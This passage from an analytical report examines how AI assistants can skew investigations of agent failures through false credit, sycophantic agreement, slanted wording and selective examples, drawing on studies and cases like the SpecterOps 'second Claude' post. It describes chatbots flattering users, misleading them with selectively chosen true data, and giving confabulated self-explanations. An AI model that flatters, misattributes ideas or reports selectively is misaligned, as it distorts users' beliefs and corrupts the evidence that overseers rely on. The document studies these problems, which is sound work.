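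Both problems can affect the same idea. An assistant might reproduce a published theory of why coding agents delete files and then call it the user's insight. The user would not learn who proposed the theory. Earp and colleagues point out that an idea cut off from its source is also cut off from the objections and corrections that other scholars have published since.

### Borderline cases

Suppose a user writes that an agent deleted a folder soon after several tests failed. The assistant can fairly paraphrase this as "As you noted, the deletion followed the failed tests." If it writes "As you noted, the failed tests made the agent hasty," it credits the user with a causal claim the user never made.

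A procedure from *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (2026) helps draw this line. The researchers had a model compare each sentence of an AI-generated peer review with the human review behind it. They labeled a sentence's idea human if it followed entirely from the human review, hybrid if it followed in part, and AI if none of it did. For a chat, the procedure would compare the idea the assistant credits to the user with everything the user had written up to then. The remark about the order of events would count as human and the one about haste as hybrid.

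In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analyzed the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The chatbots summarized what the user had said in 36.3% of their messages. The researchers noticed that chatbots often rephrased a user's remark, extended it and then told the user that it had grand implications. One referred to "the architectural shift you've just articulated". These users are not representative, and the study did not code whose ideas they were, so it cannot show how often chatbots credit users with the chatbots' own ideas, a rate that Tuor's essay also lacks.

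A vague hunch that the assistant makes precise is harder to classify. Suppose a user says that something about the retries seems off, and the assistant finds that the program keeps reusing an expired login token. The user may not be able to tell whose idea the diagnosis was. Earp and colleagues imagine reading a model's paragraph and thinking, "That's what we were trying to say." Perhaps it was, but after reading it they can no longer tell what they would have come up with alone. An accurate reply would divide the credit: "You suspected the retries. I checked them and found an expired token." Crediting the user with the whole diagnosis would hide that the expired token was the assistant's finding, which is the part an investigation most needs to check.

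Ideas that come partly from the user and partly from the assistant are probably common. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) traced who shaped the goals in 638 real conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. Users did 75 to 89% of the shaping, but the assistants' share rose as goals became more specific. A phrase like "your framing" may therefore be right about the direction of the work but wrong about the details. In the same study, ten people saw an analysis of their own conversations, and their ratings of who had contributed what moved by nearly two points on a five-point scale.

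Sometimes the assistant contributes only a name. In *A Chatbot Coined A Phrase I Really Like*, the journalist Jesse Singal (2025) describes giving Claude his critique of a medical study. Claude replied that the study suffered from "what might be called 'confirmatory research theater'". Singal searched for the phrase, found no earlier use, and wondered how to credit it. He knew the phrase came from Claude, and Claude did not attribute it to him, so this was not attribution laundering. It would have been if Claude had written "your idea of confirmatory research theater".

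Claude may also have proposed the term "attribution laundering". It first appears in Tuor's prompts in a working title that he asks Claude to adjust, just after asking for title ideas. Readers can't confirm where the term came from without Claude's replies.

### What people remember a week later

Users may misremember where an idea came from even if the assistant never falsely credited them with it. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people remember which ideas and texts they produced with a chatbot.

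The 184 participants were adults in the United States and Britain, most of whom used AI tools at least several times a week. Each person worked on eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic pollution in the oceans, and gave five ideas for each problem, using a few keywords per idea. They then wrote a sentence explaining each of the 40 ideas. They had a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences, which produced all four combinations of human and AI work. They could only paste the chatbot's text and delete parts of it, and the software blocked pasting when they had to work without the chatbot.

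About six days later, the participants saw their 40 sentences, without the original keywords, mixed with 20 they had never worked on. For each sentence they recognized, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI support, answered the same question about the sentence itself, and rated their confidence. The table gives their accuracy, estimated with a statistical model.

| How the participant got the idea | How the participant wrote the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
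|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | Alone | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| With the chatbot | Alone | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Alone | With the chatbot | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| With the chatbot | With the chatbot | 79.3% | 89.2% |

The lowest figure is the most relevant to failure analysis. When people had taken an idea from the chatbot and explained it in their own words, they usually remembered it as their own, so they were right less often than if they had guessed at random. An investigator who writes up a cause suggested by a chatbot does much the same task.

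Participants' confidence was little help in spotting errors. For these ideas it averaged 80 out of 100, compared with 85 for work done entirely alone, and was very slightly higher when people were wrong. Across the whole test, participants overestimated their accuracy by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences.

People also sometimes erred in the chatbot's favor. When they had thought of an idea themselves and the chatbot had written the sentence, they credited the chatbot with the idea about a third of the time. Using a model that separates remembering from guessing, the researchers estimated that, among the items people recognized, they remembered the source of 39% of ideas and 62% of sentences. When they had to guess, they leaned toward themselves for ideas, choosing "with AI" 43% of the time, and toward the chatbot for sentences, choosing "with AI" 60% of the time.

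The experiment shows that people can lose track of an idea's origin within a week, even without special flattery. The chatbot was GPT-4.1 mini with the plain instruction "You are a helpful assistant." The experiment did not vary whether the chatbot credited users, so it could not measure the effect of a phrase like "as you noted." Such phrases might make these errors more common, or they might change little because memory is already poor. The participants also had no chat history to consult, whereas an investigator who has kept the transcript can look up who said what.

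### One observation counted twice

Crediting the user with the assistant's idea can make one piece of evidence in a failure analysis look like two. In the deleted-folder case, the assistant suggested that failed tests had led it to act hastily. A week later, the user might misremember having noticed the haste and write, "I saw it getting hasty after the tests failed, and the assistant confirmed it." Readers would take this as two independent accounts that agree, when both came from the assistant.

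The invented figures for the Replit deletion illustrate the difference. In that example, the agent's explanation raised the probability that empty query results were the trigger from 50% to 57%. Suppose an engineer who watched the session also blames the empty results, and would be three times as likely to do so if they were the trigger as if they weren't. The probability rises to 80% if the engineer reached that view independently, but stays at 57% if the engineer got it from the agent's explanation.

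The idea can also carry more authority when the user brings it back to the assistant. In *XYEval*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) added plausible but wrong user suggestions, such as "I think the issue is in...", to tasks for AI agents. On one set of software bugs, the suggestions lowered Claude Opus 4.8's success rate from 90.0% to 75.5% and GPT-5.5's from 80.5% to 64.0%. The agents had not proposed these wrong ideas. But a user who has adopted an assistant's mistaken diagnosis may well present it the same way in the next session, and the assistant may then follow it as the user's own view. The assistant is also unlikely to disclose that it did so, since most of the models that Zhou and colleagues tested rarely acknowledged a user's suggestion that had changed their answer.

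A published case shows how crediting the user can make an assistant's agreement look like confirmation. *Co-Construction Blindness and Asymmetric Epistemic Vulnerability in Human-LLM Interaction* (Ximenes, 2026) discusses the biologist Richard Dawkins, who concluded after three days of conversation with Claude that it was conscious. Ximenes told a chatbot that this looked like an inflated ego. The chatbot suggested that loneliness might also explain it, and Ximenes objected that it was defending Dawkins. The chatbot then agreed, called Ximenes's reading more parsimonious, and blamed a bias toward respected figures in its training data. It also said that Ximenes had "applied Occam" and that it had not.

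The paper presents this exchange as documentation that models defer to famous people whose work they learned from. The chatbot gave that explanation only after Ximenes raised the charge of defensiveness. The remark about Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations, makes the concession read like a judgment of Ximenes's reasoning. But a chatbot inclined to agree might have written the same thing whether or not the bias exists. Ximenes does attribute the explanation to the chatbot, so readers can discount it. Ximenes also proposes a better test for future research, which is to ask models identical questions under the names of people who differ in authority and prominence.

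### An experiment to measure the effect

No study described so far isolates the effect of the assistant's crediting language on the user. An experiment could do so by keeping the idea the same and varying only how the assistant credits it.

Participants would investigate a failure from a prepared session log with several plausible causes. At a set point, the assistant would propose one of them. It would tell one group "As you noticed, the failed tests may have triggered this" and another "One possibility is that the failed tests triggered this." A third group would read "I noticed that the failed tests may have triggered this." A fourth would read a compliment on their work and then the "One possibility" sentence, to separate the effect of credit from that of flattery. The proposed cause would be correct for half of each group and wrong for the other half.

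The test works only if the credit given to the first group is false. Before the assistant's message, the researchers would apply the labels from *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* to everything the participant had written, and would separately analyze anyone who had already suggested the cause. Some people will have thought of the cause without typing it, so everyone would also privately list their suspicions before the message. Participants would then write up the failure in their own words. In Zindulka and colleagues' experiment, memory for ideas was worst in this condition.

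A week later, participants would say who first proposed the cause. They could also rate their own and the assistant's contributions to the core ideas on seven-point scales like those in *AI Personalization Paradox* (2026), a study of AI-assisted reading and writing. The main result would be the share of people who claim the assistant's idea as their own in the "as you noticed" group minus the share in the neutral group. If each person judges one idea, detecting a rise from 50% to 60% would take nearly 400 people per group at the conventional 5% significance level and 80% power.

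The researchers would ask participants how probable the proposed cause is, then show them the transcript and ask again, to test whether misplaced credit distorts the analysis as well as the memory. People who had counted the assistant's idea as their own independent observation should lower their estimate when they see where it came from. If they claim the idea but their estimates do not change, they have misremembered its source without this affecting their conclusion.

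## How a user and a chatbot build a shared theory

False credit concerns one idea at a time, but over a long conversation a user and an assistant can build a whole theory together. The theory becomes a co-constructed narrative when each treats the other's additions as support. The user takes the assistant's agreement as confirmation, and the assistant elaborates on whatever the user has accepted. The theory can grow detailed and consistent even without new evidence about the failure.

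### From a hunch to a finding

Suppose the user with the deleted folder finds the idea of panicking agents interesting and spends another evening on it. They open with a leading question: "Do coding agents panic when tests keep failing?" The assistant agrees and adds that repeated errors can push an agent toward drastic action. The user asks what to call this, and the assistant suggests "failure-pressure panic". When the user asks how it develops, the assistant describes three stages: errors pile up, the agent stops checking its assumptions, and it does something drastic to clear the problem.

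The next day the user pastes in the log of another session, in which an agent overwrote a settings file after a failed build, and asks whether this is failure-pressure panic. The assistant calls it a clear case. The user's draft now begins, "We observed failure-pressure panic in two separate sessions."

The user still knows only that some tests failed before the deletion and that the assistant then ran a command with the wrong path. At first they asked whether agents panic, but naming the phenomenon led them to ask how it develops and where else it occurs. Both questions assume that it exists. The second session adds little evidence, because the label fits any damaging action that follows an error. Coding agents constantly work through failed tests, so some of their mistakes will come soon after one. To find out whether failed tests make damage more likely, the user would have to compare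 how often agents do damage after failed tests and after passed ones.

People can fail to notice during a conversation how their own questions affect the chatbot's answers. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT*, a forum essay about users who believe their chatbot has become conscious, quotes someone who had considered that idea as a hypothetical. "I was asking leading questions, and it kept giving back leading responses," they wrote, adding that they realized this only in hindsight.

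### What five agreements are worth

Suppose the user starts undecided, with even odds that the failed tests caused the deletion, and the assistant agrees with the theory five times over the evening. The user reads each agreement as 3:1 evidence, meaning that they think the assistant is three times as likely to agree if the theory is right as if it is wrong. The odds then rise to

3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 to 1,

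which is a confidence of 243/244, or 99.6%.

But an agreeable assistant might endorse the theory 88% of the time if it is right and 80% of the time if it is wrong. Each agreement then multiplies the odds by only 0.88/0.80, or 1.1. Five agreements raise even odds to 1.1⁵, or about 1.61 to 1, so the correct probability is 62%. The user did the arithmetic correctly but overestimated how much the assistant's agreement depends on whether the theory is right.

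Even 62% is probably too high, because multiplying the odds treats each agreement as separate evidence. The model computes its fifth reply from a conversation that already contains the first four. If its first agreement made the others nearly certain, all five together provide about as much evidence as one, and the user should be about 52% confident.

### How agreement affects people

The figures in that example are invented, but researchers have measured how often chatbots take a user's side and how this affects the user. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) tested 11 models on 11,587 prompts about personal matters. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They took the poster's side 51% of the time on 2,000 Reddit forum posts whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

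The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. Half used a version that affirmed their actions, and half used one that did not. Those with the affirming chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The differences were larger in the other two experiments, where participants imagined being in a conflict and read a single reply. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received unsupportive replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirming ones.

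Participants also trusted the affirming chatbot more, were more willing to use it again, and often described it as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In one experiment, researchers told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Those told it came from an AI rated the source as less trustworthy, but its agreement influenced them just as much.

These experiments concerned personal disputes, in which people want to be in the right. Someone with a theory about coding agents may care less about the answer. The experiments also compared approval with disapproval, so some of the difference may come from criticism lowering people's confidence. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition because participants often took neutral replies as approval. An exploratory result suggests how agreement could distort an analysis: the affirming replies were less likely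 to mention the other person's perspective. In a conversation about a software failure, the equivalent would be leaving out other possible causes, such as a mistyped path.

### An ideally rational user

Even a careful reasoner may not be safe. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a simulated user who updates beliefs exactly as probability theory requires.

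The user wants to settle a question with one true and one false answer, and starts out 50% confident in each. In each round, the user states an opinion, choosing each answer with a probability equal to their current confidence in it. The chatbot then draws two pieces of data, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the true answer. With probability π, it reports whatever best supports the user's stated opinion, even if it has to make something up. Otherwise it picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully. The user assumes every reply is honest and updates their confidence accordingly.

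Each reply therefore multiplies or divides the user's odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. A single agreement raises the user's confidence from 50% to 60%. The user is then more likely to voice the same opinion in the next round, which gives a sycophantic chatbot another chance to support it. A user who starts at 50% reaches 99% confidence once one side has twelve more replies than the other, since 1.5¹² is about 130.

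Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false answer. This almost never happened with an honest chatbot, but it happened half the time with one that was always sycophantic, because the outcome depended on which opinion the user voiced first. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, the rate was significantly higher than with an honest chatbot.

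The researchers then tried two remedies. In one, they stopped the chatbot from inventing data but let it choose which true data to report. This lowered the rate but did not remove the effect. When the user leans toward the false answer, the chatbot can report true data that supports it 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²), because only one of the two pieces of data has to support it. A chatbot that chose at random would report such support only 40% of the time. An assistant could similarly mislead the user with the deleted folder while quoting only real lines from the log, if it mentioned the failed tests and omitted the command.

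The researchers also warned the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic, and the user tried to work out how often it was. False certainty became much rarer, but it was still significantly more common than with an honest chatbot when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic. Above that range, the user could usually detect the flattery. An effect remained even when the user was warned and the sycophantic chatbot was limited to true statements. That chatbot misled warned users more often than the one that invented data, and the researchers think this is because selective truths are harder to detect.

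The simulated user is "ideal" only in how they reason from what they are told. They hear only from the chatbot, whereas most people investigating a failure can open a log or ask a colleague. Real users may also be less easily led in some respects. Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, had language models play both sides of 23,400 conversations. When they instructed the assistant to be sycophantic, it more often spoke as though it had a mind, but the simulated users barely changed how often they treated it as having one. So an assistant might readily say that it panicked without persuading the user. But language models are a poor substitute for people, and the results varied with the model that played the user.

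Chandra and colleagues wrote in response to reports that people had come to hold alarming beliefs after long conversations with chatbots, and that some had suffered serious harm. They cite almost 300 cases collected by the Human Line Project. In two well-known cases, the person came to suspect the chatbot of flattery but was still drawn further in. Their simulation shows that someone can reach a badly mistaken theory without being careless or unwell, though it cannot explain any individual's crisis. Nothing in the cases below is evidence about the state of mind of the people who wrote them.

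### The "second Claude"

In March 2026 the security company SpecterOps published a theory about Claude's design that had come largely from conversations with Claude. *Emergent Architectural Leakage in Frontier Models* describes an evening in the summer of 2025 when Max Andreacchi, a SpecterOps consultant, asked Claude about itself. Andreacchi writes of encouraging Claude's sycophancy to keep it talking. Claude mentioned a function called window.claude.complete, which it could use from a tool that runs code. When it sent text through the function, it got replies that appeared to be from another Claude model. The post calls the two models Claude 1 and Claude 2, and presents them as a "dual-Claude architecture" that Anthropic's documentation had not disclosed.

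Andreacchi probably did see one Claude model exchange text with another, but this was an advertised feature. Anthropic's *Build and share AI-powered apps with Claude* announced that artifacts, the small apps Claude builds for users, could now "interact with Claude through an API", meaning they could send requests to a Claude model. Willison (2025), in a post with the same title, described the function on June 25, weeks before Andreacchi's conversations. He quoted some of Anthropic's instructions for it from Claude's system prompt, the text a developer puts before a conversation. The full instructions, which simonw (2025) posted as *Claude.md*, told Claude that it could use the function for "sub-Claude orchestration" and that Claude "has no memory between completions". This lack of memory matches one of the findings about Claude 2 in Andreacchi's post.

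So Claude had probably been told about the second Claude before Andreacchi asked. This isn't certain, because the conversations took place after Anthropic changed the mechanism on July 31, and the instructions may have been worded differently by then.

Claude added an interpretation by describing Claude 2 as an "optional specialized reasoning engine", which makes a request to an ordinary service sound like a hidden part of Claude. Andreacchi then asked Claude 1 to tell Claude 2 about their "collaboration" and find out what it would like to do. Claude 2 was open to the idea and suggested five kinds of joint work. The post lists the models' willingness to collaborate among the things Anthropic had not disclosed. But an assistant is likely to accept a friendly offer to work together, so this answer reveals very little about how Anthropic built the system.

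Andreacchi did make some checks. When Claude 1 concluded that communication with Claude 2 ran in only one direction, Andreacchi challenged this because replies were coming back. The objection was good, although Claude 1 was right that only it could start an exchange. Claude 1 then tried to resolve the question by asking Claude 2 where it thought its responses went. Claude 2 could not see how its messages traveled and guessed that it was talking to a person through an ordinary chat app. Andreacchi also repeated the questions in separate conversations in case Claude was making things up.

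### Asking again in a fresh session

A fresh session, with no memory or text from earlier conversations, removes the record of earlier agreement. A new assistant given only the log of the deleted-folder session might well point to the wrong path as the cause. Repeating a question can also show that the answers vary, as they did when different users asked Grok about its suspension.

Separate conversations may produce the same answer because it is right or because they share a source. In the SpecterOps case, each new conversation probably began with the same instructions about the function, and after the first round Andreacchi opened each one by naming the function. Claude would then find a second Claude every time. SpecterOps says that Claude reached this conclusion without leading questions, but Claude didn't need one if the answer was already in its instructions. A better test would ask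 the same model the same question without those instructions or the tool. If it no longer reported a second Claude, the earlier reports were a result of the setup.

Sessions with no shared instructions still share a training history. Their training text includes many stories about machines that wake up, panic or turn on their makers, and a model can draw on these when asked about an AI's inner life. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* lists experiences that separate users have reported, including a chatbot that gave itself a name, often "Nova". Similar training is a much more likely explanation for the repeated name than many newly conscious beings choosing it independently. Switching to another company's model only partly removes this shared influence, because companies train on much of the same text.

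A commenter on that essay, from the research company AE Studio, suggested instead that many people might be running into something real without the training to describe it well. The commenter mentioned a then-unpublished experiment in which suppressing a model's deception-related features made it more likely to claim subjective experience. The essay's author replied that models might be conscious, but that a special conversation with one user was very unlikely to have made them so.

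Asking more sessions the same question cannot show which reading is right, because their answers would match whether they had found a real property or repeated a common story. Changing the facts in the log can tell the user more. Suppose ten fresh sessions read the log of the deleted folder and all blame panic over the failed tests. The user could edit a copy so that every test passes, leave the wrong path in place, and show it to ten more sessions. If those sessions also find signs of panic, the explanation doesn't depend on the failed tests.

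### A taxonomy that confirms itself

Over several months, a forum user published a set of names for annoying chatbot habits, then found those habits in new conversations. The names include "Politeness Fork", for offers such as "if you want, I can...", and "Second-Order Inertia", for admitting a habit and then continuing it. *Procedural Capture and the taxonomy of inertias in a live session* (2026) applies them to a conversation with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The paper counts 24 episodes of seven existing patterns and two of a new one, "Procedural Capture", in which the model gives the user orders such as "Write: 1/2/3."

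Anyone with the transcript could make many of the same observations. The model kept making offers after the user objected, and it wrote about 600 words on its own errors in the style the user had complained about. But the transcript is not enough to confirm the audit's explanations, such as its description of Procedural Capture as an attempt to stabilize a tense conversation.

The counts also support the taxonomy less than they appear to. The person who invented the categories decided which passages fit them, apparently without a second coder. Broad categories will match passages in most conversations, so the audit needed to show that the patterns were more common here than elsewhere, or that a second reader would label the same passages. It nevertheless says that the session "confirms" the earlier patterns and concludes that they are a systemic property of the models.

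While preparing the original taxonomy, the forum user showed Google's Gemini a draft that already contained the labels. Gemini responded with unsolicited advice, and when the user objected, it diagnosed its own reply using labels from the draft. This shows that Gemini could apply vocabulary it had just read. For an independent test, the user would have needed to ask Gemini to describe the fault before showing it the labels.

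In a later audit of GPT-5.5, the forum user asked the model to analyze its own performance over ten turns. The model produced a 12-point account and coined terms for its faults, including "reputational repair" and "hidden role slippage". These explanations are confabulated, and their names make them especially easy to reuse. The forum user did not accept them as findings. They took the account as evidence that a model can describe a fault fluently and keep committing it, and concluded that such self-reports are a poor guide to safety. They also proposed two more patterns based on that session.

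The March audit points out in a closing note that adding a category based on one conversation would change the status of the whole taxonomy. It proposes a better approach, either labeling Procedural Capture a "single-session observation" or testing it on other models first. The label would show later readers how little evidence there was for the category.

### Forty discarded findings

Conversation with an assistant can also destroy a theory. *Machinery. Catharsis. Slapstick. Try-Hard*, a paper that a model helped write, began when its human author noticed that talking with GPT-5.4 was changing how they thought. The model returned their ideas in cleaner form, which felt like validation. The author wrote three rules to counter this effect, including "refuse identity authority", and tested them over eleven AI sessions. The paper lists what happened to about 40 claims that did not survive.

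Most of the informative failures came from outside the conversation. A literature search showed that other researchers had already published six of seven supposedly new ideas. One session ended with the conclusion that the rules worked entirely through the model's MLP layers and not at all through attention. The next session produced the same result in a different model. A third session then revealed that the code had been reading attention from a measuring point that didn't exist. The result had held up in two sessions because both used the same faulty code.

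The session that found the bug produced new figures, which were later overturned too. A later session revealed that the software library was corrupting one model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. The problem was visible in the model's output, so nobody had to rely on an assistant's opinion that something was wrong. When the model was loaded through another library, its most likely next word was "Hello", with 92.6% probability. When it was loaded through the faulty one, the most likely output was a comma, at 5.7%.

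Other findings disappeared when the sample grew from two to ten. But the assistant also rejected ideas too quickly. In one session, it dismissed an effect of individual words as noise, and the effect reappeared in the larger sample. In another, it advised the author to abandon the project just before an experiment whose results favored the rules. An assistant told to attack a claim will usually find an objection, so its refutation can be as uninformative as its agreement.

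In that last experiment, one person compared replies to 17 scenarios without knowing which instructions had produced them. The rater preferred the three rules in ten cases, the baseline in five and nonsense instructions in two. If the rules and the baseline were equally good, the rules would still win at least ten of the 15 cases where one of them was preferred about 15% of the time. After some 40 discarded findings, this result could easily be luck. The paper lists the single rater as a weakness and says that it "cannot claim independence" from the model that helped write it.

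It also records how readily a model will elaborate. The author typed in nine words from song lyrics, including the four in the title, and the model responded to each with a philosophical reflection.

### When conversation exposes errors

People also build bad theories without an assistant, and explaining an idea to someone else is a good way to find its faults. An assistant was trained on a wide range of text, is available at any hour and has no reputation invested in the theory. In the previous example, these advantages helped the author give up most of what they had believed.

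The odds calculation supports part of this reply. If the assistant agrees with a wrong theory 80% of the time and a right one 88% of the time, it objects to a wrong theory 20% of the time and a right one 12% of the time. An objection is therefore 1.67:1 evidence against the theory, stronger than the 1.1:1 evidence that agreement provides in its favor. A single unprompted objection would lower the user's confidence in the theory from 50% to 37.5%.

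An assistant's objection is evidence against a theory only if it is unprompted, or at least if the assistant would have raised it less often against a correct theory. A user who asks for "brutally honest" criticism will get it whether or not the theory is correct. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* makes the general point that a critic who attacks everything is no more useful than one who praises everything, because neither responds to the quality of the idea.

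An objection is most valuable when it leads to something both sides can check. Andreacchi could challenge the one-way claim because replies were visibly arriving, and the fault in the library became clear as soon as someone compared its output with another library's. Neither side can check a claim like "You panicked because you felt pressure" this way, so they can only exchange opinions. The user's objections are also an unreliable check here, because the models Yao and colleagues tested often abandoned correct answers under pushback. An assistant that withdraws a claim may have recognized a mistake or simply given in, and its reply will read much the same in both cases.

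The user also has to be willing to give up the theory. In the deleted-folder example, they could paste the command into the conversation and ask what it would delete. The assistant would trace the path to the notes folder, and the user could check this themselves. They would still not know why the assistant had written the wrong path. Panic would remain a possible explanation, with no more support than when the user first suggested it.

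## How the assistant's wording and categories shape an analysis

A shared theory takes many turns of agreement to build, but an assistant can also influence an analysis in a single reply. It can do this through the words it uses for an event, the examples it selects and the categories it sorts data into. Checking each sentence for accuracy would not reveal these influences, because none of them requires a false statement.

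### One log line, five descriptions

Suppose the log of the deleted-folder session contains this line:

`14:32:07  rm -rf ~/project/notes  (exit code 0)`

The command `rm -rf` deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation, and an exit code of 0 means the command succeeded. The user had asked the assistant to clear `~/project/tmp`. An assistant drafting the report could describe this in several ways.

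| Description | Cause it suggests | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| "The assistant panicked and deleted the notes." | Pressure from the failed tests | Gentler instructions or a calmer model |
| "The assistant misread the path." | A slip in reading folder names | Clearer folder names or a more capable model |
| "The tool lacked a safeguard against deleting the wrong folder." | A gap in the product's design | A confirmation step or automatic backups |
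| "The user let the assistant delete files without a backup." | The user's carelessness | More careful users |
| "The assistant ran `rm -rf` on the notes folder. The user had asked it to clear the temporary files." | None | None yet |

"Misread" sounds more neutral than "panicked", but it is also a guess about the cause. The assistant may never have listed the folders, in which case there was nothing to misread. The descriptions that mention a safeguard and a backup could both be accurate, whatever made the assistant write the wrong path. For almost any accident, there is some missing safeguard that would have prevented it. The choice between these two descriptions mainly affects whether readers expect the developer or the user to change something.

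The last description is the safest for an investigator who doesn't yet know the cause, but it leaves out the failed tests, which a reader who suspects panic would want to know about.

### Writing with a slanted assistant

Experiments show that an assistant's suggestions can change what people write and what they think afterwards. All the experiments described here concern social or political questions, and none tested writing about AI failures.

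Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3 whenever they paused, and could accept them word by word. A hidden instruction told the model to argue in favor of social media with some participants and against it with others.

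Participants were about twice as likely as the control group to argue the assistant's side. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favorable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The average shift in attitude was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation in either direction (0.22 and 0.19). Haste explained only part of the effect on the posts, since it was still present among people who spent four to six minutes writing.

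Few participants noticed the slant. The assistant's suggestions seemed unbalanced to 10% of those whose opinion they matched and 30% of those whose opinion they contradicted.

This experiment did not measure attitudes beforehand or test a warning, but a later study by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues did both. Four of the five researchers from the 2023 study also worked on the later one, so it is not an independent replication. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes its two experiments. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing, some of them with suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favored it. The attitudes of those who received suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position than the control group's, on a five-point scale. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% who accepted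 none of the suggested text. Another group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing and shifted less, so the influence did not come only from new information.

In the second experiment, the researchers measured the attitudes of 1,097 people weeks before asking them to write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who wrote with a slanted GPT-4 moved toward its position, while the control group did not. Most of those who received the slanted suggestions thought they were reasonable and balanced. The researchers warned some participants about the bias beforehand and told others immediately afterwards, but neither step reduced the shift. The researchers measured only short-term effects, so it is unknown whether the new attitudes lasted.

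The Transmitter raises the objection that people who understand the technology might be harder to influence. Many people who write about AI failures know the technology well, but these experiments did not test such people separately.

### "They weren't wrong"

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how the suggestions influence writers. They had 19 people write about social media with a slanted assistant, then interviewed them while replaying each session. Many participants had begun judging whether they agreed with the suggestion instead of working out what they thought themselves. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because "they weren't wrong". Participants still felt in control because they could reject or edit anything, but they could not choose which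 ideas the assistant offered.

The researchers also analyzed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic roughly quadrupled the odds that the topic appeared in the essay. If someone would otherwise have had a 10% chance of mentioning loneliness, this would raise it to about 31%. The odds that people wrote about the topic in their own words were 1.65 times as high when they had seen a suggestion on it.

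These figures are correlations and probably overstate the effect. The assistant continued whatever the participant had typed, so someone who had already begun a sentence about loneliness was more likely to see a suggestion about it. Still, the risk described in the interviews could easily arise in an investigation. If an assistant suggests that failed tests put the agent under pressure, the investigator may confirm that the tests failed, find nothing wrong with the suggestion and never look at the path.

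The researchers in all these studies gave the assistant its slant, so the results show the effects a slant can have, but they don't show that ordinary assistants have one about AI failures. The suggestions also appeared in the middle of the writer's sentences, whereas people who write up a failure often ask a chatbot for a whole draft.

### More confident than the writer

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested whole drafts from assistants with no assigned slant. In the main study, 1,501 adults in the United Kingdom each wrote paragraphs on three political proposals. For each proposal, Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then wrote another version from the writer's paragraph, bullet points or numerical rating of the proposal. The writers edited this version until it reflected their opinion. About 10,000 readers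 rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI had written some of them.

On scales from 0 to 100, the AI-assisted paragraphs made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident. The gain in confidence was largest for writers whose own paragraphs seemed least confident. It was 18.3 points for those at the 10th percentile, compared with 2.6 at the 90th. Across all the rating scales, the differences shrank but did not disappear when the assistant only had to improve or rewrite the person's own paragraph.

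In a failure analysis, a writer's hesitation can be informative. A writer who says "The failed tests may have had something to do with it" has not established the cause. If an assistant changes this to "The failed tests triggered the deletion", readers will think the cause has been established. Röttger and colleagues measured readers' impressions and did not count lost qualifications, so their study shows only that such a change is plausible. Writers also seemed friendlier and less angry in the drafts, so the drafts did not make everything more dramatic and could make a serious complaint look milder than its author intended.

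People edited only 23% of the drafts, mostly lightly, and preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases. In a follow-up with 669 new writers, some saw pop-up warnings, for example that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often people edited the drafts or preferred them. In another follow-up, the researchers instructed the assistant to preserve the writer's position. Extremity rose 6.2 points with the instruction and 7.4 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

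The changes may also affect readers' opinions. In a further experiment with 7,996 people, AI-written paragraphs moved readers' views 1.41 points more than human-written ones on a 100-point scale. The difference was 2.87 points for drafts that had greatly changed how the writer came across, and close to zero for drafts that had changed it only a little.

### Which examples reach the report

Selection can mislead readers even when every example is genuine. Suppose an agent deleted the wrong files in 12 of a company's 1,000 recorded coding sessions. Three of those deletions followed failed tests and nine did not. An analyst asks an assistant for three good examples of agents deleting files under pressure, and it finds the three that followed failed tests. Every quotation in the report is accurate, but readers never learn about the other nine deletions. The request caused much of the problem,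 and a human research assistant might have answered it the same way.

Examples also spread because they are funny. In *Gluing Pizza, Eating Rocks, and Counting Rs in Strawberry*, Sarkar (2025) criticizes researchers who use "stupid AI answers" to argue that AI systems need fixing. The title refers to well-known cases from 2024, including advice to glue cheese to pizza and to eat a small rock every day.

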